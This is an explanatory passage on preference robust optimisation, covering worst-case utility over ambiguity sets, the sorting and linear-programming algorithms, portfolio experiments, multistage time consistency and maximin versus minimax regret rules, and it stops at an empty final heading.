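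Assuming concavity raises the worst-case value of (8,2) further. This option is a blend of (10,10), (9,1) and (3,3) with weights 1/14, 3/4 and 5/28. Under a concave function, its value is at least the weighted average of the three values, which is at least 13/14 × (−7) = −6.5. Under a quasi-concave function, its value only has to be at least the lowest of the three, so the small share of (10,10) does not raise the bound. Under the maximin rule, an adviser who assumes concavity would therefore strictly prefer (8,2) to (3,3), while one who assumes only quasi-concavity would find them tied.

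The tie is misleading here. By the argument about (6,2), every quasi-concave function that fits the answers ranks (8,2) at least as high as (3,3), and some rank it strictly higher, so the adviser should take (8,2). Wu and colleagues' method confirms this if the adviser normalises at (3,3) instead of (10,10), because the worst-case value of (8,2) is then at least 0.

### From infinitely many functions to a finite list

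The adviser can find these values by hand when there are two scores and two answers, but needs a procedure for minimising over an infinite set of functions when there are hundreds of outcomes and dozens of answers.

The worst-case function ψ satisfies all the assumptions that define the ambiguity set R. Every φ in R gives a blend of X and Y at least the lower of φ(X) and φ(Y), which is at least the lower of ψ(X) and ψ(Y). The worst-case value of the blend is therefore also at least the lower of ψ(X) and ψ(Y), so ψ is quasi-concave. Similar arguments work for monotonicity, the Lipschitz bound, the normalisation and the comparisons. So ψ is itself in R, and this single function attains every worst-case value. The same argument doesn't work for expected utility, because the lowest of several expected utilities is usually not an expected utility.

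The next step replaces whole functions with their values at a few points. Take a prospect X worth v. The prospects strictly better than X form a convex set that does not contain X, so there is a flat boundary through X (a line when there are two scores) with all of them on one side. On the other side φ never exceeds v. On the better side it can rise only as fast as the Lipschitz bound allows. So φ never lies above a function of the form

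h(Y) = v + max { s · (Y − X), 0 }

where s · (Y − X) multiplies each change in outcome by a slope and adds the results. The slopes in s are never negative and add up to at most the Lipschitz constant. The graph of h is flat up to the boundary and then climbs like a ramp. Haskell and colleagues called such functions "hockey sticks", and Wu and colleagues call them kinked majorants. The lowest of any collection of them is always monotone and quasi-concave, so they can also be used to build functions.

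For (2,5), the relevant kinked majorant has slopes 0.75 and 0.25:

h(y₁, y₂) = −7.25 + max { 0.75(y₁ − 2) + 0.25(y₂ − 5), 0 }

This function gives (10,10) the value 0, (3,3) and (1,9) the value −7, and (9,1) the value −3. It therefore fits both answers and belongs to R, so (2,5) may be worth as little as −7.25.

The adviser now makes a list of the prospect used for normalisation and the two prospects in each comparison. K comparisons give a list of J = 2K + 1 prospects. (Wu and colleagues choose the normalising prospect so that it is at least as good as all the others, as (10,10) is here.) Some function in the class passes through a proposed set of values exactly when each prospect θ on the list has a kinked majorant that does not fall below the value of any other prospect θ′. For each ordered pair, this requires

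either v(θ) ≥ v(θ′), or v(θ) + s(θ) · (θ′ − θ) ≥ v(θ′)

For concave functions, the second inequality would have to hold for every pair, and the problem would be a linear program. Afriat's theorem uses inequalities of the same form, with prices as the slopes. The "either-or" makes quasi-concavity hard to handle. The set of quasi-concave functions is not convex, because averaging two of them can produce a function that is not quasi-concave. For example, max{y₁ − 5, 0} and max{y₂ − 5, 0} are both monotone and quasi-concave, but their average is 2 at (9,1) and (1,9) and 0 at their midpoint, (5,5).

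Haskell and colleagues' 2018 version handles each either-or constraint by adding a variable equal to 0 or 1, which makes the problem a mixed-integer linear program. Fifty comparisons give 101 prospects and 10,100 ordered pairs, and the computation can grow exponentially with the number of these variables.

### Sorting from best to worst

In 2022 Wu and colleagues divided the task in two. The *value problem* is to find the worst-case value of every prospect on the list. It can be solved by minimising the sum of the values, because a single function attains all the minima. The *interpolation problem* is to find, for a new prospect X, the lowest v for which some kinked majorant at X stays at or above all the values already found. The value problem takes more computation, but the adviser solves it only once per interview.

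The algorithm for the value problem handles prospects from best to worst, which removes the either-or condition, so each step needs only linear programs. This works because a kinked majorant at θ never drops below the value of θ. It is therefore at least as high as the value of every prospect worth no more than θ, and only better prospects can constrain it.

The algorithm starts a sorted list with the normalising prospect, whose value is 0. It then solves a linear program for each remaining prospect, using only the prospects already on the list, and caps the result at the last value on the list. It moves the prospect with the highest result to the list, fixes its value and repeats.

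In the example, (10,10) comes first with value 0. The linear programs give −7 for (3,3) and −9 for both (1,9) and (9,1), so (3,3) comes next. The client said that (1,9) is at least as good as (3,3), so the value of (1,9) must be at least −7. It also comes later in the order, so its value can be at most −7. The same applies to (9,1). The final values are therefore 0 for (10,10) and −7 for the other three points.

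The number of linear programs is on the order of J². For 50 comparisons it is at most 5,050, which is large but manageable. Evaluating a new prospect afterwards takes only about log J linear programs, since a binary search can find its place in the sorted list.

### Which options reach a given level?

To choose the best decision, the adviser needs to know which prospects have a worst-case value of at least v. Wu and colleagues call this the acceptance set at level v, and they prove that it is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. It has a simple construction:

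1. Take every prospect on the list that is worth at least v, and lower all its outcomes by the same amount until the Lipschitz bound guarantees a value of v and no more.
2. Add all blends of these lowered prospects.
3. Add everything that is at least as good as one of these blends on every outcome.

The steps follow from the Lipschitz bound, quasi-concavity and monotonicity, in that order. Wu and colleagues' theorem shows that no other prospect is guaranteed to reach v. The worst case therefore follows entirely from these deductions, and an adviser could explain any worst-case value to a client by showing the blend behind it.

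For v = −7 in the example, lowering (10,10) by 7 gives (3,3), and the other three prospects stay where they are. The acceptance set consists of everything at least as good, on both scores, as some blend of (3,3), (1,9) and (9,1). It contains (8,2). It does not contain (2,5), but the blend of 5/8 of (3,3) and 3/8 of (1,9) is (2.25, 5.25), which is only 0.25 higher on each score. Lowering that blend by 0.25 costs at most 0.25 in value, so (2,5) is worth at least −7.25. The kinked majorant above showed that it may be worth no more. (Doubling the Lipschitz constant would double every value in the example and leave the ranking unchanged.)

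For a given level, checking whether any available decision leads to a prospect in the acceptance set is a convex problem if the decisions form a convex set and the outcomes are concave in the decision. Splitting a budget among assets meets both conditions. A decision that reaches a high level also reaches every lower one, so the adviser can use binary search, starting in the middle of the sorted list and then moving up or down. With 101 prospects this takes about seven checks, plus one last optimisation to find the exact level.

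Suppose the client can divide the money between (8,2) and (2,5). Neither alone is worth more than −7 in the worst case. Putting a third in the first and two thirds in the second gives (4,4), which has a worst-case value of −6, and no other split does as well. The adviser didn't need the client's two answers for this, since −6 is the lower of the two scores, 4, minus 10.

### When only the distribution matters

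So far φ may treat the states differently. A client might value an extra $100 more in a recession than in a boom, even if the two are equally likely. The adviser can often rule this out and assume law invariance, which means that two prospects with the same distribution of outcomes have the same value. If the states are equally likely, rearranging a prospect's outcomes among them then leaves its value unchanged. Requiring equal probabilities is a mild restriction, because the adviser can split the states into equally likely ones whenever their probabilities are rational numbers.

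If the two scores in the example are payoffs in equally likely states, (1,9) and (9,1) are the same lottery. One of the client's answers then implies the other, so the adviser needs only one question to get all the values in the quasi-concave column.

Law invariance also has a larger effect when each outcome is a single amount of money. Together with monotonicity and quasi-concavity, it implies that X is worth at least as much as Y whenever X dominates Y by second-order stochastic dominance. In that case, X pays at least as much in every state as some blend of rearrangements of Y. Each rearrangement is worth the same as Y, so the blend is worth at least as much as Y. For example, lottery G pays $1,200 or $1,600, and lottery H pays $1,000 or $1,700. A blend of six parts H and one part H with its outcomes swapped pays $1,100 or $1,600, and G pays at least as much in both states. The adviser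 can therefore rank G above H before asking anything, without assuming expected utility.

In principle, the computation now has to include every rearrangement of every prospect on the list. A prospect over twenty states has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ rearrangements. Wu and colleagues avoid listing them by treating the search for the most restrictive rearrangement as an assignment problem, which matches states to states. Linear-programming duality then replaces each prospect's rearrangements with constraints whose number grows only with the square of the number of states. The sorting algorithm still solves on the order of J² linear programs, but each one is larger.

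### How well does it work?

Wu and colleagues tested the method on two problems. The portfolio problem used quarterly returns on 212 assets from 2006 to 2016, which gave 40 scenarios. In the capital-allocation problem, a financial institution divides a budget among its sub-units, each of which counts as an attribute. The speed tests used 20 sub-units and 20 scenarios, so each prospect was a list of 400 numbers.

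The table compares the sorting algorithm's average running time, in seconds, with that of the commercial solver Gurobi applied to the mixed-integer version of the value problem. Both were measured without assuming law invariance.

| Comparisons | Portfolio, sorting | Portfolio, mixed-integer | Capital, sorting | Capital, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 13 | 6 |
| 30 | 26 | 16 | 344 | 297 |
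| 40 | 68 | 29 | 816 | 5,343 |
| 50 | 143 | 81 | 1,570 | 32,022 |
| 70 | 379 | 500 | not run | not run |

With 50 comparisons in the capital-allocation problem, sorting took about 26 minutes and the mixed-integer solver took almost nine hours. But the 2018 mixed-integer formulation is the better choice for short questionnaires. In the portfolio problem, the solver was faster than sorting up to 50 comparisons, and few clients would answer that many.

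The sorting time also grows faster than the number of linear programs, because each program gets larger too. In the capital-allocation problem, going from 20 to 50 comparisons increases J² about sixfold, but the average time rose more than fifteenfold, from 101 to 1,570 seconds. With law invariance, 50 comparisons took 6,732 seconds and 80 took nearly eight hours. Almost all of this time is spent on the value problem. Once that is solved, finding the best allocation takes under five seconds, even with 80 comparisons. An adviser could therefore compute the values overnight and then try out many decisions quickly, but could not easily update the values between questions in a long interview.

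To test the recommendations, Wu and colleagues simulated a client with a known preference function. This function was the certainty equivalent under a utility function that is linear for losses and curves gently for gains. The client compared randomly drawn pairs of assets. In each of 500 runs, the program then built portfolios from 20 randomly chosen assets, and the researchers scored them with the client's true function.

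With law invariance, the average score was close to the true optimum after about ten comparisons. Without it, scores improved with more answers but always stayed lower. A smaller test with five assets, where the client's best portfolio puts everything into one asset, shows the same difference. The law-invariant version found this portfolio once the client had answered more than five questions. The basic version needed more than twenty to stabilize and still ended slightly short of the optimum.

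Wu and colleagues suggest that law invariance helps because the simulated client's preferences really are law-invariant. The link with second-order dominance probably also accounts for much of the gain, since it gives the adviser many correct rankings without asking the client. In the capital-allocation problem, the law-invariant version again did better than the basic one but approached the optimum more slowly. Wu and colleagues conjecture that this is because rearranging states carries information from one scenario to another but never from one attribute to another. The adviser still has to learn from the client's answers how the client trades one sub-unit's revenue against another's.

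These results come from favourable conditions. The simulated client answered every question without error, and the true preference function satisfied all of the method's assumptions. Wu and colleagues describe ways to relax the comparisons for clients who make mistakes, but their experiments include no such client. The client was also only mildly risk-averse, as the single-asset portfolio indicates. The tests therefore show how quickly the method learns when its assumptions hold, but not how it would perform with a very cautious client or one who dislikes blends.

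## How is the worst case found for an expected-utility maximiser?

The worst case is easier to find if the client maximises expected utility. Each comparison is then a linear inequality in the utilities of the outcomes, so if two utility functions fit the client's answers, their average fits too. The ambiguity set is therefore convex, and the either-or conditions that slow down the quasi-concave method are no longer needed.

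In return, the adviser has to assume that the client obeys the independence condition. For a client who chooses as in Allais's example, the ambiguity set would be empty.

### A sure option and a gamble

Suppose outcomes run from 0 to 1. The client's utility function is increasing and concave, with u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and a slope of at most 2. The client has said only that a sure 0.3 is at least as good as a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. The coin flip has an expected utility of 0.5, so u(0.3) is at least 0.5. The adviser must choose between a sure 0.5 and a gamble that pays 0.8 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0.

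Before the client answers, the lowest possible utility function is the straight line u(y) = y, because a concave function with these endpoints can't fall below it. An adviser who knows only that the client dislikes risk would therefore choose as if the client were indifferent to it. Delage warns about this side effect of fixing the utility function at two points.

The answer raises the lowest function. A concave function that starts at (0, 0), is at least 0.5 at 0.3 and ends at (1, 1) can't fall below the straight lines joining (0, 0), (0.3, 0.5) and (1, 1). These lines form utility A. Its steepest slope is 5/3, so it satisfies every assumption and is in the ambiguity set.

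| Utility function | Sure 0.5 | 80% chance of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (worst case before the answer) | 0.500 | 0.640 |
| Utility A (worst case after the answer) | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| Utility B | 1.000 | 0.800 |

The maximin rule picks the gamble. Utility B, the smaller of 2y and 1, also fits the answer, since it gives 0.3 a utility of 0.6. It describes a client for whom outcomes above 0.5 are no better than 0.5. That client prefers the sure option by a wide margin, which matters if the adviser is more concerned about regret than about low values.

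In this example, utility A is the worst case for both options because no function in the set is lower at any point. With more complicated answers, the worst utility function usually differs between options, and the adviser needs a program to find it.

### The linear program

Armbruster and Delage set out such a program in *Decision Making under Uncertainty when Preference Information is Incomplete*. It applies when every lottery in the comparisons has finitely many outcomes. For a risk-averse client, the derivation has four steps.

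Let y₁ < y₂ < … < y_N be the outcomes that appear in the comparisons, together with the lowest and highest possible outcomes. In the example, these are 0, 0.3 and 1. The comparisons depend only on the utilities of these outcomes, u₁, …, u_N.

Any concave function that fits the answers can be replaced by one that joins its values at the listed outcomes with straight lines. The new function gives every comparison the same result, and it is still increasing, concave and no steeper than before. Between the listed outcomes it is never higher than the original, because a concave curve lies on or above its chords. The adviser therefore needs to consider only functions made of straight lines with kinks at the listed outcomes, which reduces the search over infinitely many functions to a search over N numbers.

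**Find the utility of the option's own outcomes.** Suppose the option pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ. These amounts may fall between the listed outcomes. A concave function made of straight lines is equal, at any point, to the lowest straight line that stays on or above all its kinks and endpoints. The program therefore gives each xᵢ a line with slope mᵢ and intercept cᵢ, and pushes it down as far as it will go:

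minimise Σᵢ pᵢ(mᵢxᵢ + cᵢ)

subject to

- mᵢyⱼ + cᵢ ≥ uⱼ and mᵢ ≥ 0, for every i and j
- Σⱼ [P(Wₖ = yⱼ) − P(Yₖ = yⱼ)] uⱼ ≥ 0, for every answer "Wₖ is at least as good as Yₖ"
- L ≥ s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_{N−1} ≥ 0, where sⱼ = (uⱼ₊₁ − uⱼ)/(yⱼ₊₁ − yⱼ)
- u₁ = 0 and u_N = 1

The third condition keeps the function increasing and concave, with a slope of at most L. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (Liu, Chen and Xu, 2021) uses this form of the slope limit.

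The adviser wants the option with the highest worst-case value, so this minimisation sits inside a maximisation over the options. Every linear program that has a solution has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value, and the dual of a minimisation is a maximisation. The adviser can therefore replace the minimisation with its dual, and a computer can solve the whole problem as a single maximisation. Delage credits part of the success of robust optimisation to this step.

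The dual also has a meaning that an adviser could explain to a client. It searches for the best guarantee that follows from the client's aversion to risk and the client's answers. In the example, 0.5 is the average payoff of a lottery with a 5/7 chance of 0.3 and a 2/7 chance of 1, so a risk-averse client finds a sure 0.5 at least as good as that lottery. The client also said that 0.3 is at least as good as the coin flip. Replacing 0.3 with the coin flip therefore makes the lottery no better, and leaves a 9/14 chance of 1 and otherwise 0. The sure option must be worth at least 9/14, or 0.643. The same two steps turn 0.8 into a 6/7 chance of 1, so the gamble is worth at least 0.8 × 6/7, or 0.686. (When the slope limit affects the worst case, the dual uses that as well.)

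In the dual, the option's outcomes appear only as upper limits on the averages of such lotteries. A portfolio's return is a linear function of how the adviser divides the money, so the combined problem is still a linear program. Eighty comparisons between two-outcome gambles give at most 322 listed outcomes. With 50 scenarios for the portfolio, there are at most 16,100 conditions of the first kind, which a modern solver handles easily.

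If the portfolio must be necessarily preferred to a benchmark, the program instead minimises the portfolio's expected utility minus the benchmark's. The worst utility function is low at the portfolio's outcomes and high at the benchmark's, so the list must also include the benchmark's outcomes.

### Gambling on losses, and prudence

Many people avoid risk when they stand to gain but take risks to escape a loss. Their utility function is S-shaped, convex below a reference point and concave above it. To allow for this, the adviser adds the reference point to the list and requires the slopes to increase below that point and decrease above it. These conditions are still linear.

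The second step of the derivation no longer works for losses, because a convex curve lies on or below its chords. Suppose a client has utility 0 for losing $1,000 and 1 for losing nothing. A straight line between these points gives a $500 loss a utility of 0.5. But a convex function can stay at 0 until the loss has shrunk to $500 and then rise, so the worst case is 0. This function has a kink at $500, which may not appear in any of the client's answers, so the adviser has to list the option's own outcomes too. A linear program still finds the worst case for a given option, but choosing the best portfolio becomes harder. Even with one known S-shaped utility function, a portfolio can be better than all similar ones and still be far from the best.

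Prudence is the assumption that the slope of the utility function is convex, so the slope drops quickly at first and then more slowly. Prudent people save more when their future income becomes less certain. Utility A isn't prudent, because its slope falls abruptly from 1.67 to 0.71 at 0.3.

Ruling out such jumps can make a large difference. If the adviser in the example assumes prudence, the worst-case values rise to 0.7222 for the sure option and 0.7231 for the gamble, which is almost a tie. The worst utility function now follows 2y − (10/9)y² up to about 0.68 and is a straight line from there to (1, 1). (The gain depends on the slope limit. Without it, utility could shoot up just above 0, and prudence would not raise the two values at all.)

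The change at 0.68 doesn't occur at any outcome in the answer or the options, so a list of those outcomes isn't enough for a prudent client. One solution is to treat the slopes on a fine grid as the unknowns. Convexity of the slope is a linear condition, and the utilities are areas under the slope curve, so this is also a linear program. A finer grid brings the result closer to the exact worst case.

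### The portfolio experiment

Delage's portfolio simulation, in which the worst-case approach kept improving while the exponential fit did not, also tested the assumption of prudence. It used stock returns for 350 companies from 1993 to 2011 and based each week's portfolio on the previous 50 weekly returns.

Relative risk aversion, −y·u″(y)/u′(y), measures how strongly someone dislikes risking a given fraction of their wealth y. For the investor's hidden utility function it equals 20/y, so it falls as wealth grows. An exponential utility function has relative risk aversion that rises with wealth, which is why more answers could not correct the exponential fit.

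The scores are again certainty equivalents under the investor's true utility, in percentage points of return.

| Utility function used | 5 questions | 20 questions | 80 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted exponential | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Fitted straight lines | −0.60 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Worst case, risk-averse | −0.14 | −0.08 | 0.06 |
| Worst case, risk-averse and prudent | −0.13 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
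| True utility function | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

A negative number means that the investor would have preferred a certain return of zero. After 20 questions, every method that wasn't given the true utility function had a negative number. The worst-case approach did best among them, but it took 80 questions to produce portfolios that the investor would prefer to a certain return of zero.

By then it was hardly better than the straight-line fit. This is expected, since the worst-case utility for a risk-averse client also consists of straight lines. The fit uses one set of heights for the kinks, while the worst-case approach covers every set that the answers allow. After 80 answers, those sets differ little. Delage reports no margins of error, so the difference between 0.05 and 0.06 may mean nothing.

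Assuming prudence improved the result at every stage without requiring any extra questions. After 80 questions, it closed a third of the remaining gap to the true optimum. But this investor was in fact prudent. If a client weren't, the assumption could exclude their true utility function, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

### Utility as a probability

Jian Hu and Sanjay Mehrotra found another way to describe these ambiguity sets. Wu and Xu (2022) explain in *Preference Robust Modified Optimized Certainty Equivalent* that Hu and Mehrotra confine outcomes to a bounded interval and scale utility to run from 0 to 1. An increasing utility function then has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, so the adviser can read u(y) as the probability that a random target is no higher than y, and an option's expected utility as its chance of reaching the target. Under utility B,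 the target is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so a sure 0.5 always reaches it.

On this reading, the client's answer about 0.3 means that the target has at least an even chance of being 0.3 or lower. More generally, each comparison limits the average of a known function of the target:

average over targets t of [P(W ≥ t) − P(Y ≥ t)] ≥ 0

Statisticians call such averages moments. Finding the worst utility function is then the same problem as finding the worst probability distribution with given moments, which researchers in distributionally robust optimisation had studied for decades. Hu and Mehrotra's version also leads to a linear program, and it can use certainty equivalents as well as comparisons.

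An adviser may instead start from a fitted utility function and protect the client against errors in it. Liu and colleagues consider every utility function within a chosen distance, or radius, of the fitted one. One of their distance measures, the Kantorovich distance, is the area between the two utility curves when both run from 0 to 1. Utilities A and B are 0.15 apart by this measure. If the functions are piecewise linear, finding the worst case is again a linear program, but someone has to choose the radius. With utility A at the centre, a radius of 0.2 would include the client for whom 0.5 is enough, but a radius of 0.1 would not.

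When the assumptions don't imply that the worst function consists of straight lines, the adviser can still use straight lines as an approximation. For one attribute, Liu and colleagues show that the approximation differs from the true function by at most the slope limit times the largest gap between neighbouring grid points. With a slope limit of 2 and points 0.025 apart, the error in utility is at most 0.05.

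### Two attributes

With one attribute, disliking risk and having a concave utility function are the same thing. With two they are not, as Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization*, explain. They call a client multivariate risk-averse if the client would rather be sure of getting one good attribute and one bad one, with a coin flip deciding which is which, than flip a coin between getting both good and both bad. For low levels x₀, y₀ and high levels x₁, y₁, this means

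u(x₀, y₁) + u(x₁, y₀) ≥ u(x₀, y₀) + u(x₁, y₁)

The function x + y − xy, with both scores between 0 and 1, has this property. It gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) a utility of 1 but gives their blend, (0.5, 0.5), only 0.75, so it is neither concave nor quasi-concave. It could represent the preferences of the company that wants either a first-rate engineer or a first-rate negotiator, which the quasi-concave method had to exclude.

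The adviser can find the utility of an outcome by pushing a line down onto the kinks only if the utility function is concave. For functions that may not be concave, Wu, Zhang and colleagues divide the possible outcomes into a grid of rectangles and cut each rectangle into two triangles. The approximate utility function forms a flat surface over each triangle, because such a surface can always pass through the utilities at three corners but seldom through those at four. A linear program finds the worst such function for a given decision, and a separate search looks for the best decision.

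The approximation error has a simple bound if the utility function is increasing and its slope in each attribute is at most L. Within a rectangle, both the true and the approximate utility lie between the utilities at the worst and best corners, which differ by at most L times the sum of the rectangle's width and height. With a slope limit of 2 and sides of 0.025, the error is at most 0.1, twice the bound for one attribute. If every outcome in the comparisons is a grid point, the approximate function also satisfies the client's answers, and the error in the worst-case value has the same bound. Otherwise, the approximation can violate an answer that the original function satisfied. Wu, Zhang and colleagues prove more general bounds for the ambiguity set, the best worst-case value and the chosen decision.

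The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of attributes. A grid with 41 levels per attribute has 1,681 points for two attributes and 68,921 for three. For more than two attributes, Wu, Zhang and colleagues use a mixed-integer program in which extra variables identify the piece of the grid that contains each outcome. In their two-attribute tests, the mixed-integer program gave the same results as the linear program but took much longer. It also worked for three attributes, but was again slow.

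### Unknown risk measures

Banks often describe their attitude to risk with a risk measure rather than a utility function. Erick Delage and Jonathan Yu-Meng Li applied the worst-case approach to risk measures in 2018. The decision-maker accepts some general properties of the measure, such as that diversification never increases risk, and compares pairs of risky positions. The program then finds the position with the lowest risk under the most pessimistic measure that fits those properties and comparisons.

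One such measure, shortfall risk, is the smallest amount of cash that must be added to a position to bring its expected loss down to an acceptable level. A loss function determines how much large losses count. If that function is only partly known, the robust version requires enough cash to reach the acceptable level under every plausible loss function. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier model that uses certainty equivalents and the decision-maker's attitude to very large losses to narrow down the loss function.

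Wu and Xu study someone who can spend part of an uncertain future income now. In the standard version of this problem, the person chooses an amount x to maximise x plus the expected utility of what is left. This adds money to utility, so replacing u with 100u changes the best x, although both functions represent the same preferences. Wu and Xu replace x with u(x) in the sum, so the best x no longer depends on the scale of u, and then maximise the worst case over the plausible utility functions.

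### Decisions in stages

When an investor decides more than once, the adviser must settle whether the worst-case utility function may change between decisions. Liu and colleagues use a small example to show that this affects both the guarantee and the plan. An investor puts everything into the first of two assets for two periods, aiming to maximise the sum of the expected utilities of the two returns. In the first period the asset returns 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. After a return of 0, it returns 0.6 for certain in the second period. After a return of 0.8, it returns 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. The ambiguity set contains only two functions: u¹(y) = min{3y, 0.5y + 0.5} and u²(y) = 2y − y².

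| Point in the tree | Expected utility under u¹ | Expected utility under u² |
|---|---|---|
| First period | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Second period, after 0 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Second period, after 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

If one function has to apply to the whole tree, the worst is u¹, which guarantees a total of 0.45 + ½(0.80 + 0.85) = 1.275. Letting the function vary can lower this guarantee but never raise it. Allowing a different function in each period changes nothing here, because u¹ is the worst in both. If the function can also depend on what happened in the first period, the worst after the good return is u², and the total falls to 0.45 + ½(0.80 + 0.82) = 1.26.

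The more cautious version does have an advantage when the investor can also use the second asset, which returns 0.6 for certain after the good first period. An adviser who plans from the start with one function for the whole tree will still put everything into the first asset at that point. This is because the worst function overall is u¹, which is a straight line over these returns, and the first asset has the higher average. Once the good return has arrived, though, only the remaining period counts, and the worst function for the planned portfolio is u², which gives it 0.82. Moving a fifth of the money into the second asset raises the worst-case value to 0.84, so the adviser will want to abandon the plan.

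Liu and colleagues call a model time-consistent if the best plan at the start remains the best at every later point. They prove that, under some technical conditions, a model is time-consistent when each point in the tree has its own ambiguity set and the worst function can be chosen separately there. The adviser can then work backwards from the last period, solving a one-period problem at each point.

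Whether the extra caution is justified depends on the client. A client with one stable utility function can't have u¹ after bad luck and u² after good luck, so for that client the figure of 1.26 is based on a case that can't occur. Liu and colleagues argue that tastes do depend on history. An investor who has lived through hard times may have become more cautious, and people valued wearing a mask very differently in 2020 than in a normal year. For such clients, a separate ambiguity set for each point describes their preferences accurately, and the adviser should repeat the questions as circumstances change.

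Separate sets also allow faster computation. In Liu and colleagues' tests on an investment and consumption problem with separate sets, solving the whole tree at once took about an hour for six periods, because the tree already had 15,625 scenarios. A method that works backwards on sampled scenarios took about 11 minutes, and it solved a 50-period problem in three to five and a half hours. That method isn't available when one function has to apply to the whole tree, so an adviser with a long planning horizon may have to use separate sets and accept the extra caution, even for a client whose tastes never change.

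## Should one guard against a low value or against regret?

Under the maximin rule, the adviser chooses the gamble because its lowest possible expected utility is 0.686, compared with 0.643 for the sure option. But for a client with utility B, the sure option is worth 1 and the gamble only 0.8. Choosing the gamble therefore gains 0.043 if the client has utility A but loses 0.2 if the client has utility B. An adviser who thinks the possible gain doesn't justify the possible loss can instead compare the options by how much the client might lose by taking one rather than the other.

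### The two rules

Suppose the adviser chooses X when Y was also available. The pairwise regret of X against Y is the most the client could lose by this choice:

r(X, Y) = max { φ(Y) − φ(X) : φ in R }

The maximum regret of X is its largest pairwise regret against any available option. The maximin rule maximises the lowest value of φ(X), while the minimax regret rule is

minimise over X: max over Y: r(X, Y)

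The test for necessary preference already gives these numbers. It finds the lowest value of φ(X) − φ(Y), which is −r(X, Y). For the client who accepted the sure loss of $500, the test gave −0.05 for lottery A against lottery B and −0.35 for B against A. The maximum regrets are therefore 0.05 for A and 0.35 for B, so the minimax regret rule picks A, whereas the maximin rule picked B.

The two rules also disagree about the sure option and the gamble. To see why, take a third utility function, C, which joins (0, 0), (0.3, 0.5), (0.8, 1) and (1, 1) with straight lines. It fits the client's answer and all the assumptions.

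| Utility function | Sure 0.5 | 80% chance of 0.8 | Loss from taking the sure option | Loss from taking the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.643 | 0.686 | 0.043 | 0 |
| B | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0 |

No function in the set produces a larger loss for either option. A concave function can't fall below the line segment from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.8, u(0.8)), so u(0.5) is at least 0.3 + 0.4u(0.8). The gamble's advantage is then at most 0.4u(0.8) − 0.3, which can't exceed 0.1. Because u(0.8) is at least u(0.5), the sure option's advantage is at most 0.2u(0.5), which can't exceed 0.2. The sure option is therefore the choice under the minimax regret rule.

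Since u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, an option with an expected utility of 0.686 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 68.6% chance of the best outcome and a 31.4% chance of the worst. A maximum regret of 0.1 means that the client gives up at most the equivalent of ten percentage points in the chance of the best outcome.

Papers use "minimax" for both rules. Statisticians tend to minimise losses instead of maximising values. Minimising the largest loss is the maximin rule if a loss is a value with a minus sign, and the minimax regret rule if a loss is the shortfall from the best available option. For this reason, Savage (1972, first published 1954) discusses loss and "negative income" separately in *The Foundations of Statistics*.

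The adviser can reduce the largest expected regret further by drawing lots. Suppose the adviser takes the gamble with probability one third and the sure option otherwise. A client with utility C then loses 0.1 with probability two thirds, and a client with utility B loses 0.2 with probability one third. Either way the expected loss is 0.067, and any other probability would increase the larger expected loss. After the draw, however, the client has one of the two original options, with the same maximum regret it always had, and may ask why the adviser left the choice to chance. Under the maximin rule, drawing lots doesn't help here, because utility A is the worst case for both options.

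### Reasons to protect the floor

Maximin guarantees the gamble's absolute value, which is at least 0.686 if the client's true utility function is in the set. This is useful when the client has to reach some minimum and cares much less about any value above it.

The rule also makes sense for groups. Suppose the three utility functions belong to three members of a committee. The member with utility A is the least satisfied whichever option the committee takes, so the maximin rule selects the gamble, which is better for that member. Savage's group minimax rule uses regret instead. It applies to people who share a utility function but disagree about probabilities. For each act, the group compares what each member expects to lose relative to that member's own favourite, and it takes the act whose largest loss is smallest. Applied to the committee, the same idea favours the sure option, whose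 largest regret is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for the gamble.

The argument is stronger for a group than for a single client. All three committee members exist, so a sacrifice for the member with utility A helps someone. A single client has at most one of the three utility functions, so the adviser may be making the sacrifice for a utility function the client doesn't have. But the group reading assumes that 0.7 means the same level of satisfaction for every member.

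Maccheroni's axioms describe a person who would use the maximin formula for their own choices. Besides a complete and continuous ranking, they require two key conditions, which Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva set out in 2015. One is convexity, which means that a random draw between two equally good lotteries is at least as good as either of them. Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, explains why a cautious person might agree. Suppose you know that one of x and y is worth 1 to you and the other 0, but you don't know which. If you pick one, it may be worth 0. A coin flip between them has an expected utility of 0.5, whichever is worth 1.

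The evidence that people think this way is mixed. Cerreia-Vioglio cites Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's review of twenty experiments. People departed from indifference to such draws in almost all of them, but most of the departures were toward convexity in only half.

The other condition is independence, but only for mixtures with the best outcome. If you add the same chance of that outcome to two lotteries, their order must not change. The maximin formula meets this condition when every utility function gives the best outcome the same value, because the added chance then changes all the expected utilities in the same way. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin expected utility* developed a parallel theory for a person with one utility function and several possible probability distributions.

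An adviser's client may be bolder than these axioms assume, but Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues offer another reason for caution when the client's preferences are incomplete. Suppose the client has to choose, and takes the sure outcome whenever in doubt between it and a lottery. Under standard conditions, only one complete ranking is consistent with this habit, and it orders lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent. This is a maximin rule applied to certainty equivalents, and the change of scale matters. In the example, the rule selects the sure 0.5 because a client with utility B finds the gamble only as good as a sure 0.4.

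### Reasons to limit regret

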